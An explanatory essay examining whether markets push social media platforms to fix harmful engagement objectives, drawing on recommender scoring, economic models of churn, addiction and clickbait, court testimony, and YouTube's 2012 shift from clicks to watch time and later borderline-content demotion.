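# Do platforms self-correct when engagement objectives backfire commercially?

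## The claim that markets correct a badly chosen engagement objective

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the content each user of a platform sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed or the next video on YouTube. Its designers give it an objective, which is a quantity to increase. On most large platforms, the objective is some form of engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, comments, shares or time spent. Critics blame engagement objectives for misleading headlines, political hostility and harm to teenagers. A common reply is that a badly chosen objective needs no outside remedy because users and advertisers will leave, revenue will fall, and the company will change the objective to recover the lost revenue.

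### How attention becomes revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, charges most of its users nothing and sells advertisers the chance to show them ads. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion, or about 98%, came from advertising (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. Over the year, the number of ads rose by 10% and the average price by 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising revenue.

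In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Laura Edelson and colleagues write that platforms can show more ads when people visit more often or stay longer. Companies therefore tune their feeds to raise session length, engagement and daily return visits. The paper concludes that such feeds are "good for advertisers first and users second".

None of this tells a program which post to put at the top of one person's screen at 8:15 in the morning. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), explains that platforms have no good way to connect so small a decision to long-term revenue or happiness. Engagement gives them an answer within seconds, for every post. So the software first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a model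 trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts in roughly descending order of score:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

X, formerly Twitter, has published its weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, X's model makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to the moderators minus 234. Take two invented posts. A user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a political taunt and a 2% chance of replying, so the taunt scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 and goes above the photo. If the model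 also predicts a 0.03% chance that the user will report the taunt, its score drops to about 0.05 and the photo wins. (X makes further adjustments after the sum, for instance to stop one author filling the feed.)

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, so a "badly chosen objective" can be as small as a wrong number in a settings file. It can also be the target that managers give the team running the recommender, since the team uses that target to decide which software changes to keep.

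### Why every objective is a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. Clicks are a proxy for interest, but misleading headlines can draw clicks from people who aren't interested in the article itself. In *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, Facebook employees Blank and Xu described people who opened an article and came straight back to the feed, often because it wasn't what the headline had led them to expect. A ranking that rewards only clicks counts each of those visits as a success, and publishers who write such headlines gain readers. Facebook added reading time to its ranking to help identify these visits. But reading time is also a proxy. Yu and Tas had already pointed out in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* that one person may spend ten seconds on a story because they enjoy it and another because their connection is slow.

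More recent work finds the same problem with replies and reposts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their personal values, then compared the feed of accounts each user had chosen to follow with the "For You" feed that X's recommender assembles. X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people react to what provokes them. The study did not track who left X, so it provides evidence that the proxy is faulty but not that this hurt the company.

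### The claim in five steps

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this claim to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a trial over Instagram's effects on children. He said people assume that maximising attention is good for Meta, but if users have a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had gone further a week earlier, saying he found it "hard to imagine any instance where prioritizing safety isn't good for revenue" (Huamani and Ortutay, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*, 2026).

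Spelled out, the argument is a chain:

1. The objective harms someone.
2. That person can tell.
3. They reduce their use of the platform, or their spending on it.
4. The platform traces the loss to the objective.
5. The platform changes the objective.

At its strongest, this argument needs few assumptions. Even a company that cares only about money has a reason to complete the chain. A small loss could be enough to prompt it, since 1% of Meta's advertising revenue for a single quarter is about $630 million, which would pay for many engineers to look for the cause. The last step can also be easy. Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Facebook, argued in a 2019 exchange that it is important to be able to change objectives quickly when problems surface. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later dropped time spent as a criterion. The transcript, *Debate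 on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, is mostly about whether advanced AI would seek power. LeCun did not say that market pressure had caused Facebook's changes, and he called the shaping of corporate objectives a problem of law, economics and policy. His remarks therefore support the feasibility of step five but little else in the argument.

Markets correct the objective only if all five steps happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have. All five would then happen about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

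Zuckerberg told the court that he holds to a "basic assumption" that people use a thing more when it is valuable to them (Education Week, 2026). If that were always true, engagement would be an excellent proxy for value and there would be little to correct. Where it is false, people keep using a product that serves them badly, so the company doesn't see the fall in revenue that should alert it to the problem. The claim therefore needs a middle case, in which engagement is a misleading signal for the recommender for a while but the harm later shows up in a metric the company watches.

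### Where the penalty can come from

The most direct channel is users, and the number to watch is retention, the share of users who keep coming back over weeks or months. Zuckerberg said that people who don't feel safe eventually "go and join another community", which assumes that there is another community to join. Mosseri acknowledged in his testimony that "problematic use", which he defined as spending more time on Instagram than one feels good about, definitely happens. Such a person has completed step two but has not reached step three.

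Advertisers can act without waiting for users. Many worry about brand safety, the risk that an ad appears beside content that damages the advertiser's reputation. Mark Zuckerberg cited this concern in October 2021, when he called the idea that Facebook pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical" because advertisers tell the company they don't want their ads near it (The Guardian's *Mark Zuckerberg hits back at Facebook whistleblower claims*). This pressure is real but limited, because advertisers have a commercial reason to object to what appears next to their ads, but much less reason to object to a feed that keeps a fifteen-year-old awake with inoffensive videos.

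Creators can stop posting or move elsewhere. Narayanan writes that engagement ranking makes their reach, and so their income, unpredictable, and that services such as the newsletter platform Substack attract them partly by offering steadier revenue. But creators leave because of their own losses, so those who benefit from a bad objective have good reason to stay.

Investors can punish a company through its share price. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, notes that Meta's financial filings have warned for years that revenue may suffer if users leave or engage less. It adds that the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in February 2022, on reports that its active users had fallen for the first time. But the warning is about too little engagement, so investors who read it will press the company to replace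 an objective that drives users away and will defend one that keeps them.

The company's own experiments can detect a loss before any of these groups complains. In an A/B test, the platform gives randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compares their behaviour with that of users who kept the old one. Because the platform assigns the versions at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Most tests are short, but in a long-run holdout the platform keeps the test going for months or years so that slow effects, such as users leaving, have time to appear.

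How much can these tests catch? Narayanan answers by imagining four people who quit an app:

- One was bored. Engagement ranking exists to prevent this.
- One was absorbed for two hours and felt bad afterwards. An ordinary A/B test can detect this, by counting how many users in each group open the app on later days.
- One enjoyed the app for six months and then decided that it had done them no lasting good. The platform sees the departure but has made countless changes in the meantime, and it can afford long-run holdouts for only a few important decisions.
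- One was content personally and quit over press reports of harm to other people or to democracy. Narayanan considers this impossible to measure by experiment, even in theory.

A test that compares users under a new objective with a comparison group misses harm that affects both groups equally. Suppose the new objective makes public debate so poisonous that 2% of all users leave in disgust. Both groups live in the same society, so each loses 2% of its users. The difference between them is zero, and the test shows no effect.

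### Where critics think the chain breaks

Some of the people harmed are not customers. Someone who never opened an account has no use to reduce, so step three cannot happen for that person. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who argued against LeCun in the 2019 exchange, described externalities as "the things not stated in the given objective function" that suffer when a system pursues that function. He drew a comparison with air pollution, which governments can measure and tax, whereas the manipulation of people's preferences is very hard to put a price on. He also argued that LeCun's own example, Facebook's change of objective, showed that the company had put the wrong objective into a system reaching billions of people, and that the replacement still operated inside a company built to maximise profit.

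Arturo Bejar's email to Zuckerberg on October 5, 2021, sent while he was working at the company, gives a reason to doubt step four. *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Bejar, 2023), as the email was titled when made public, describes a "critical gap" between how the company approached harm and how people experienced it. Bejar also wrote that he believed the leadership cared deeply about users, but even a well-meaning company cannot trace a loss to a harm that it doesn't recognise.

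Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave internal documents to Congress, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) that the company's leadership knew how to make its products safer, and that when profit and safety conflicted it "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". On her account, the market does not correct the harmful objective because that objective is profitable. At the hearing, which Ortutay and Klepper covered, she said that engagement-based ranking brings longer sessions and more frequent visits, and therefore more money. A Facebook spokesman objected that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram, and Haugen agreed that she was relying on the documents for those subjects. Zuckerberg's rebuttal cited the 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", a score for comments, reactions and reshares. GoLocalProv's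 *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* quotes him as saying the company made the switch knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook.

Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that, as with cars, the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable one. This position is milder but still contradicts Mosseri. His statement is easier to refute than the claim that markets correct a badly chosen objective, because he allowed for hardly any exceptions and one clear conflict between safety and revenue would count against him. The claim about markets can hold despite many such conflicts if the losses eventually outgrow the gains, a condition that economists have tried to state in formal models.

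### What would count as a correction

People often confuse three outcomes when they argue about whether markets correct a bad engagement objective: fixing the objective, fixing a commercial symptom, and reducing harm. A platform might fix the objective by cutting the weight on clicks. X's code instead offers an example of fixing a commercial symptom. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software that inserts ads sorts the ranked posts into brand-safe ones and the rest, and places ads only among the safe ones. This resolves an advertiser's complaint but doesn't change the weights that lifted the offending post. Demonetisation similarly removes the ads from a video but leaves the video online. Neither kind of fix guarantees less harm. A new objective can bring new harms, and harm can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the law.

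Self-correction, strictly, means that a platform changes its own objective because the old one was costing it money, and not because a law or court required the change. It therefore presupposes a commercial backfire: a loss of users, use, advertising revenue or share value that the objective caused. Five questions test the claim against any real case:

1. What did the objective reward?
2. Did the platform lose money or users because of it?
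3. Who noticed the problem, and through which channel?
4. What did the platform change: the objective, or only a symptom?
5. Did the harm fall?

Changes in revenue alone don't show whether a poor engagement objective caused losses. A company whose revenue grew by 26% may still have lost users to a poor objective if it would otherwise have grown by 30%, and a company whose revenue fell may have suffered from a recession. Published randomised experiments, where they exist, are the best way to separate these effects. Evidence about harm is usually thinner, because companies report revenue and daily users each quarter but mostly don't publish the measurements that would show whether people are better off.

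## When economic models predict correction

Suppose a platform can show its users one of two feeds. The useful feed earns $3.00 per user per month, and 2% of its users leave each month. The baiting feed, full of headlines and quarrels that people find hard to ignore, earns $3.90, but 3% of its users leave each month. These figures are invented, but they are enough to work out which feed a company that cares only about money should choose. A user's value to the platform over her whole stay is

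V = r / (q + d)

where r is monthly revenue, q is the monthly rate of leaving, and d is the discount rate, the percentage by which the company marks down money for each month it has to wait. If the company is perfectly patient, d is zero and the formula is just monthly revenue multiplied by the average stay (1/q months). Users stay 50 months on the useful feed and about 33 on the baiting feed, so a user is worth $150 on the first and $130 on the second. Greed alone should make the company drop the baiting feed, as the claim about markets predicts.

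Fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Monthly leaving rate, baiting feed | Monthly discount rate | Value of a user, useful feed | Value of a user, baiting feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | $150 | $130 |
| 2.6% | 0 | $150 | $150 |
| 2.4% | 0 | $150 | $162.50 |
| 3% | 3% | $60 | $65 |

The company breaks even on baiting its users at a leaving rate of 2.6% and profits below that. The formula does not include users' reasons for staying. They may have come to like the feed, or may dislike it as much as ever but have nowhere else to go.

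The last row models an impatient company with a discount rate of 3% a month, which makes a dollar due in a year worth about 70 cents today. At that rate, the baiting feed is worth more than the other feed, even though users leave it one and a half times as fast. The two feeds are worth the same at a discount rate of about 1.3% a month, or 15% a year. That rate would be high for a company as rich as Meta, but a start-up short of cash might use a higher one, and so might a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's figures.

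In a two-week A/B test, the baiting feed earns more in every row. With 10,000 users on each feed, it brings in about $19,400 and the useful feed about $14,900, because hardly anyone has had time to leave. Even at the 3% rate, only 150 people leave the baiting feed in those two weeks, compared with 100 who leave the useful one.

The baiting group earns more than the other group each month for about 26 months, and its cumulative revenue stays ahead for about 74. A year-long holdout would therefore still pick the wrong feed if the analysts only added up revenue. They would have to count departures and project them forward, which takes a lot of data. Monthly leaving rates of 2.4% and 2.8% lie on opposite sides of the break-even point, but over two weeks they mean 120 and 140 departures out of 10,000, a difference that could be due to chance. If people take three months to tire of the baiting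 feed, a two-week test would end before the extra departures began.

The formula takes the rate at which users leave as given. Economists and computer scientists have modeled what determines that rate, including why an unhappy user might stay.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item hooks it, goes straight on to the next. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave whenever an item fails to hook the impulsive self. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They call the chance that an item hooks the user its "moreishness", by analogy with potato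 chips.

Write p for moreishness, v for the average value of an item to the user, W for the value of whatever else she could be doing, and s for the chance, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more. Then, on average:

session length = 1/(1 − s) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − s) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants. The second covers the items she goes on watching after she has had enough, each of which costs her W. With v = 3, W = 1 and s = 0.5, the formulas give:

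| Moreishness | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 0 |
| 81% | 0 (she has quit) | 0 |

As a company moves down this table, its metric triples and then collapses, and the paper compares the collapse to a user going "cold turkey". The paper also proves that when the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The company will surely respond to this commercial backfire, but if it still judges by session length, it will go back to 80%, where users return and gain nothing.

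Engagement is sometimes a better guide to what benefits users. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, session length and user benefit rise together at first, then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the setting with the longest sessions can differ from the best one for users in only two ways: its content is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. Where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users, so Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" is roughly right for such content.

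The company could find out which kind of content it has by counting the people who stay away. In a version of the model where users have different alternatives to the app, those with the best alternatives leave first. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. A team that looks only at average session length among visitors will miss the drop in visitors.

Kleinberg and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions that favour correction. They assume that users can accurately judge, before opening the app, what a visit will do for them, and that users never form a habit. Someone who misjudges the app, or who finds it harder to stop each month, would keep using it after the model predicts she would quit.

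### When creators adapt or leave

The discussion so far has treated content as fixed, but creators decide what to make based partly on what the platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how they compete. Each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming tricks" such as misleading headlines. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks, and refuse any item that would leave them worse off than not looking. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement score among those a user would accept.

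Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is strictly worse for users than random recommendation when all users are equally tolerant of tricks, plain content has some value to them, and tricks cost creators less than quality does. The simplest case is when tricks cost nothing. If a creator's content leaves users with any benefit, a rival can outscore it by adding a few more tricks, so competition continues until users get no benefit. Under random recommendation, creators have no reason to invest in tricks or quality, so users get plain content. If plain content has no value to users, both methods leave them with no benefit.

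When users are identical, ranking by engagement doesn't hurt the platform, because in the paper's main example it produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality would. The company therefore has no reason to change, even though users get nothing out of it.

Ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality when users differ widely in their tolerance. In the paper's example, there are two creators and many distinct types of user. Each creator can realistically aim at only one type, a small part of the audience, so neither invests much in quality, and total engagement is lower than it would be under quality ranking. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore do better to rank by quality, provided it could measure quality, which is often hard to observe. The comparison with random recommendation also becomes less clear when users vary.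 With two types of user, engagement ranking produces more engagement than random recommendation in some cases and less in others.

The model also implies that tricks and quality should appear together, because a creator who adds tricks must also offer more quality to stop people refusing her work. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the correlation was weak (0.13 in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed). Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, because people may like an angry post for its anger. A more serious weakness is that users in the model know what an item is worth to them before they open it, whereas clickbait depends on users not knowing.

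Creators can also leave. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform where users quit for good if a recommendation is too far from their interests, and creators do so if their audience is too small. Its simplest example has six users and two creators, A and B, who each need three viewers. Two users like only A, three like only B, and the sixth likes both but prefers B.

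A short-sighted platform gives everyone their favourite and scores 5.87 points of engagement in the first round. But A has only two viewers and quits. Her two fans then find nothing they want and quit too, so engagement settles at 3.87. A patient platform sends the sixth user to A and scores 5.5 in every round.

Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that, in some cases with arbitrarily many users and creators, the short-sighted method ends with no users and no engagement, although a patient platform could have kept everyone. In their proof, each user needs recommendations from all but one of the creators. Two creators each fall one viewer short and leave. Too few creators then remain to fill anyone's feed, so every user leaves.

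That example is contrived. The paper also shows that the short-sighted method can do very badly when users' and creators' tastes are random, but this result still depends on the platform knowing everyone's tastes exactly and on nobody who leaves coming back. The model is relevant because its ranking gives each user the best match available today rather than baiting anyone, so a company that looked for unhappy users would find none until the creators had gone.

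Planning for the long run may not be enough either. Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) prove that finding the best long-run plan is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to reach any fixed fraction of the best. This means that no known method can do either in a reasonable time for every large platform. The problem is easier if only creators leave, as in the model in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020). In that case, a computer can quickly find a plan that is provably not too far from the best. Real platforms would have to rely on rules of thumb. Giving priority to creators with the smallest potential audience did well in Huttenlocher and colleagues' simulations.

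It also matters which users leave. In the 2025 model in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, the damage comes from losing the users who care most about quality. When they leave, the quality of what remains falls, which can drive out others, and a platform of any size can decline this way. The formula V = r / (q + d) does not capture this because it treats the loss of any one user as having no effect on the rest.

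### When competition makes matters worse

Zuckerberg's argument relies on users having another community to join. Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model this case in *Addictive Platforms*. They call a service addictive if its features make it less attractive to join but harder to stop using after joining. In their model, users see how addictive each platform is, decide which ones to join, and then divide a limited amount of time among them. The platforms are free and earn more the longer users stay.

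If each user could join only one platform, competition would work as Zuckerberg suggested, and users would end up on platforms with no addictive features. But people use several apps, so up to a point a platform can add addictive features without losing users, and draw their time away from its rivals.

A second platform can help or harm a user, depending on how scarce her time is. If she would spend all her free time on a single platform even without addictive features, a monopolist gains nothing by adding them. Two competitors would each gain by adding them, because each can take time from the other, and she ends up worse off. If she has plenty of time, a monopolist makes its service more addictive until she almost refuses to join. Competition can restrain this, since she can refuse one platform and keep the other.

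In the paper's numerical example, a user with 0.6 units of time gets a net benefit of about 0.15 from a monopolist, compared with 0.11 from two competitors. A user with 1 unit gets no net benefit from the monopolist, compared with about 0.07 from the competitors.

The scarce-time result relies on the generous assumption that a monopolist will leave out addictive features if it gains nothing from them. Ichihashi and Kim don't need this assumption in a second version of the model, where addictive features cost money to develop. If the features cost enough, competition makes platforms more addictive however much time the user has. The platforms would then all earn more if they agreed to limit addictiveness, but none can profit by doing so alone. A company in this position may keep its objective even if it knows exactly what is wrong with it.

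The model has a single user, who has no friends on any platform and foresees the effect of addictive features before she joins. Its pessimistic conclusion about competition therefore doesn't depend on users being fooled.

Rivalry can also push a company to compete on something other than its objective. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, a 2024 paper that models users who disengage, considers an Instagram competitor that switches to extremely addictive content, so that its users open the app less often but stay longer. Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, and may give up so much profit this way that people use Instagram more than before, but the competitor's content remains just as addictive.

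### When advertisers pay

An advertiser's objections probably carry more weight with a platform than a user's. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) models a platform that is funded by advertising and hosts content that is "unsafe" for brands, and compares the amount of moderation that is best for the platform with the amount that is best for society. If users and advertisers both favour the unsafe content, the platform is likely to remove too little of it. If advertisers' preferences conflict with users', it is likely to remove too much. Advertisers can therefore force a platform to change, but the change will serve their own interests and may remove posts that do more good than harm. The working-paper version adds that competition between platforms can also distort these decisions.

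Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, compare platforms funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions. Moderation can attract users, so even a purely self-interested platform has a reason to do some. In a later version, Liu and colleagues (2022) find that a platform funded by subscriptions always gains from better moderation technology, while one funded by advertising may not. They also find that, because the technology makes mistakes, a profit-maximising platform may remove a larger amount of moderate content than of extreme content. A company's count of removed posts is therefore poor evidence that harm has fallen.

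In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a fixed fee and earn nothing from extra time have no reason to be addictive. But users aren't always better off, because under some conditions they lose more from the fee than they would have from the addictive features.

### The conditions for correction

These models differ too much to combine into one theory, but together they indicate what must be true before a company will fix its objective for financial reasons.

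The models predict correction only when the harm falls on people who give the platform time, money or work. Harm to people without accounts changes neither r nor q, so it doesn't affect which feed the company prefers. Most of these models leave such people out. Madio and Quinn, however, compare the platform's choice with what is best for society and find that the two generally differ.

The models predict correction only when users can leave easily. In the opening example, even a perfectly patient company gives up the baiting feed only if it raises the leaving rate from 2% to more than 2.6%. Anything that keeps unhappy users from leaving, such as ten years of photographs or a class group chat, makes that increase less likely. Friends may even keep each other on a platform when all of them would rather leave together, a possibility that economists have tested by experiment. The users in these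 models have no such ties, so the models probably overstate how quickly real people would leave.

The company also has to be patient and measure for long enough, and it can fail at either. A patient company that relies on two-week tests will choose the baiting feed by mistake, while an impatient one will choose it on purpose even with perfect measurements. From outside, the two look the same until evidence of the long-run loss reaches the managers. If the choice was a mistake, they should then change the objective without outside pressure. If they keep it, they may be impatient, or they may be caught in the trap that Ichihashi and Kim describe, where each company would lose too much by changing first.

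## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube replaced its main objective in 2012 after its own engineers found that the old one was working badly. Their accounts don't mention a lawsuit, a regulator or an angry advertiser, so this is a favourable case for the claim that markets correct bad objectives.

### What clicks rewarded

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it showed everyone the same popular videos on one "Trending" page. Few people watched them, the engineer Cristos Goodrow recalled in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. By early 2011, when Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations, the team was using machine learning to maximise clicks, and views were rising quickly.

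Ranking videos by clicks encouraged thumbnails and titles that led viewers to videos they didn't want. Goodrow gave an example in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). A user searches for footage of a recent fight and clicks a video with a thumbnail of a punch and a title about a knockout, but it shows a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user tries another video, then another. In an August 2012 post to creators, YouTube gave another example of what the old ranking had encouraged: "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?"

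Suppose Ana clicks on five misleading videos and watches each for 20 seconds, while Ben watches one 20-minute match. Ana produces five times as many views, but Ben watches for twelve times as long. A recommender that maximises views will therefore steer viewers like Ben towards watching the way Ana does.

Goodrow's team saw in its data that people were hopping between videos instead of finishing them. In September 2011 he emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, other things being equal, the company should aim to increase watch time. It took him six months to persuade them, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay drawing on investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.

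### The switch in 2012

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in which videos it suggested. Views fell by about 20% in a day. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Goodrow told Business Insider. He felt proud at some moments and panicked at others until the data showed that visitor numbers were holding steady and watch time was rising. In October, YouTube began extending the change to search results. It reported "less clicking, more watching" in its experiments but gave no figures.

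The new ranking accounted for everything the viewer would watch after the next video, as well as that video. Some creators had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. In August, YouTube warned creators against both tactics, because neither would help under the new ranking unless people went on to spend more time on YouTube overall. Some creators had already lost much of their audience. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos (misleading ones, in Goodrow's view) and could no longer pay his mortgage.

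Accounts differ on whether total viewing time rose immediately. YouTube wrote in August that it had. Softpedia (2012) reported in May that total time on the site was down, apparently inferring this from the fall in views. It also reported that people were spending 3.95 minutes on each video, up from 3.39 in January and 2.96 in March 2011. The answer may depend on the starting date. If views had fallen by 20% since January, total time would have been about 7% lower. But Softpedia put views at about the same level as a year earlier, which would make total time about a third higher than it was then.

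The growth over the next four years is much clearer:

| Date | Hours watched per day |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | about 130 million |
| December 2014 | over 300 million |
| July 2015 | over 500 million |
| October 2016 | 1 billion |

The 2012 figure is YouTube's monthly total divided by 30. Business Insider gave the figures for 2014 and 2015, and reported that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the switch. Growth averaged roughly 60% a year over the whole period. Smartphones and faster connections were spreading at the same time, so the growth can't all be attributed to the new objective.

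### Why YouTube changed course

Ranking videos by clicks raised view counts, but YouTube couldn't easily make money from those views, because a view that lasts a few seconds leaves little room for ads. YouTube also had to pay to store and stream the videos. Softpedia noted that, as far as Google had revealed, YouTube had never made a profit. The company also wanted some of the several hours a day that the average household spent watching television. In August 2012, it told creators that more viewing would bring more revenue.

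Here, frustrated users and the company wanted much the same thing. Misleading videos harmed YouTube's own users, who could tell within seconds that they had been misled and stopped watching. YouTube recorded this, so it could find out about the problem without anyone leaving the site.

Whether this was strictly a self-correction depends on what counts as a loss. Goodrow did not report that YouTube had lost users or revenue because of clickbait, and the number of visitors stayed level through the switch. YouTube had lost viewing that a better ranking would have produced. The evidence also comes mostly from Goodrow and his employer, who have reason to present the change as a success. But YouTube gave creators the commercial reasons at the time, so he did not invent them afterwards.

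### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, YouTube's technical leader, Shishir Mehrotra, announced a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, supported it. MediaPost's *How YouTube's big goal backfired* quotes her later recollection of some colleagues' reaction: "They thought it would break the internet!" According to Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's book, the team sometimes accepted changes that reduced watch time in the short term, but only after calculating the loss. In 2016 it made about 150 small changes that each affected watch time by about 0.2%. If all of them were gains, they would compound to about 35% (1.002¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.35).

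YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. In *You know what’s cool?*, Goodrow (2017) described watch time as a better guide than views to whether someone "really enjoyed" a video. It probably is, but a company that judges every software change by watch time will keep whatever lengthens viewing, including changes that only make it harder to stop, as moreish content does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

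Goodrow defended the watch-time goal in February 2026, before the Los Angeles jury that had heard Zuckerberg the week before. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he said, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). He added that YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations. He was describing the present design; in August 2012, YouTube had told creators that it was "optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session". The plaintiff's lawyer told jurors that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price. The jury found YouTube and Meta negligent the following month, and YouTube said it would appeal.

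### What watch time rewarded

Rewarding watch time favoured creators who could generate a lot of it. According to Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads*, gamers such as PewDiePie did well, as did media companies with the resources to post long videos every day, but some individual creators struggled to keep pace. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. Goodrow admitted in 2021 that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

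Still, the time people spend on a video is some evidence of whether they like it. Park, Naaman and Berger (2016), in *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, analysed 1,125 random videos and 1,814 viewings timed by a browser extension that 158 people had installed. In both samples, people watched a larger share of videos that had more likes per view and, to a lesser extent, of videos that had more negative comments. In the random sample, when likes per view were one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference between videos), people watched about 9 percentage points more of the video, compared with about 2 points for negative comments. These are correlations, and Park and colleagues could not tell whether upsetting videos hold people's attention or whether people who watch for longer find more to complain about.

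YouTube's remedy was to survey viewers. They rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos with four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. It keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions.

A spokeswoman said the recommender shifted to "satisfaction" in 2016, when YouTube was also making its final push for a billion hours. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported that YouTube had since introduced two more internal metrics. One measured all time on the site, including time spent on comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, and to reward content acceptable to advertisers and the public. According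 to people familiar with the plans, both metrics influenced recommendations, search, advertising and creators' pay, but YouTube had not settled how to define quality. YouTube declined to comment on the metrics and would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

Surveys would have detected the living-room pundit's misleading thumbnail, but they are much worse at detecting a video that pleases its audience and harms someone else. Becca Lewis, then a researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike on its latest videos. Goodrow acknowledged in 2021 that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube would have to overrule such a viewer's rating, which it began to do more widely in 2019.

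### The 2019 change to borderline content

YouTube calls videos "borderline" if they come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as videos claiming that orange juice cures cancer. Human evaluators judge whether videos in a sample are misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. A model trained on their judgments scores the rest, and the recommender demotes videos classed as borderline, even if their predicted watch time and satisfaction are high.

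YouTube said this change led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to. It also reported drops in other countries, and had extended the change more widely by March 2021. The 70% figure excludes viewing that came through search, subscriptions or links from other sites. If these recommendations had supplied half of all borderline viewing, the total would have fallen by 35%, or by less if some viewers found the same videos another way. YouTube also decided which videos counted as borderline, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

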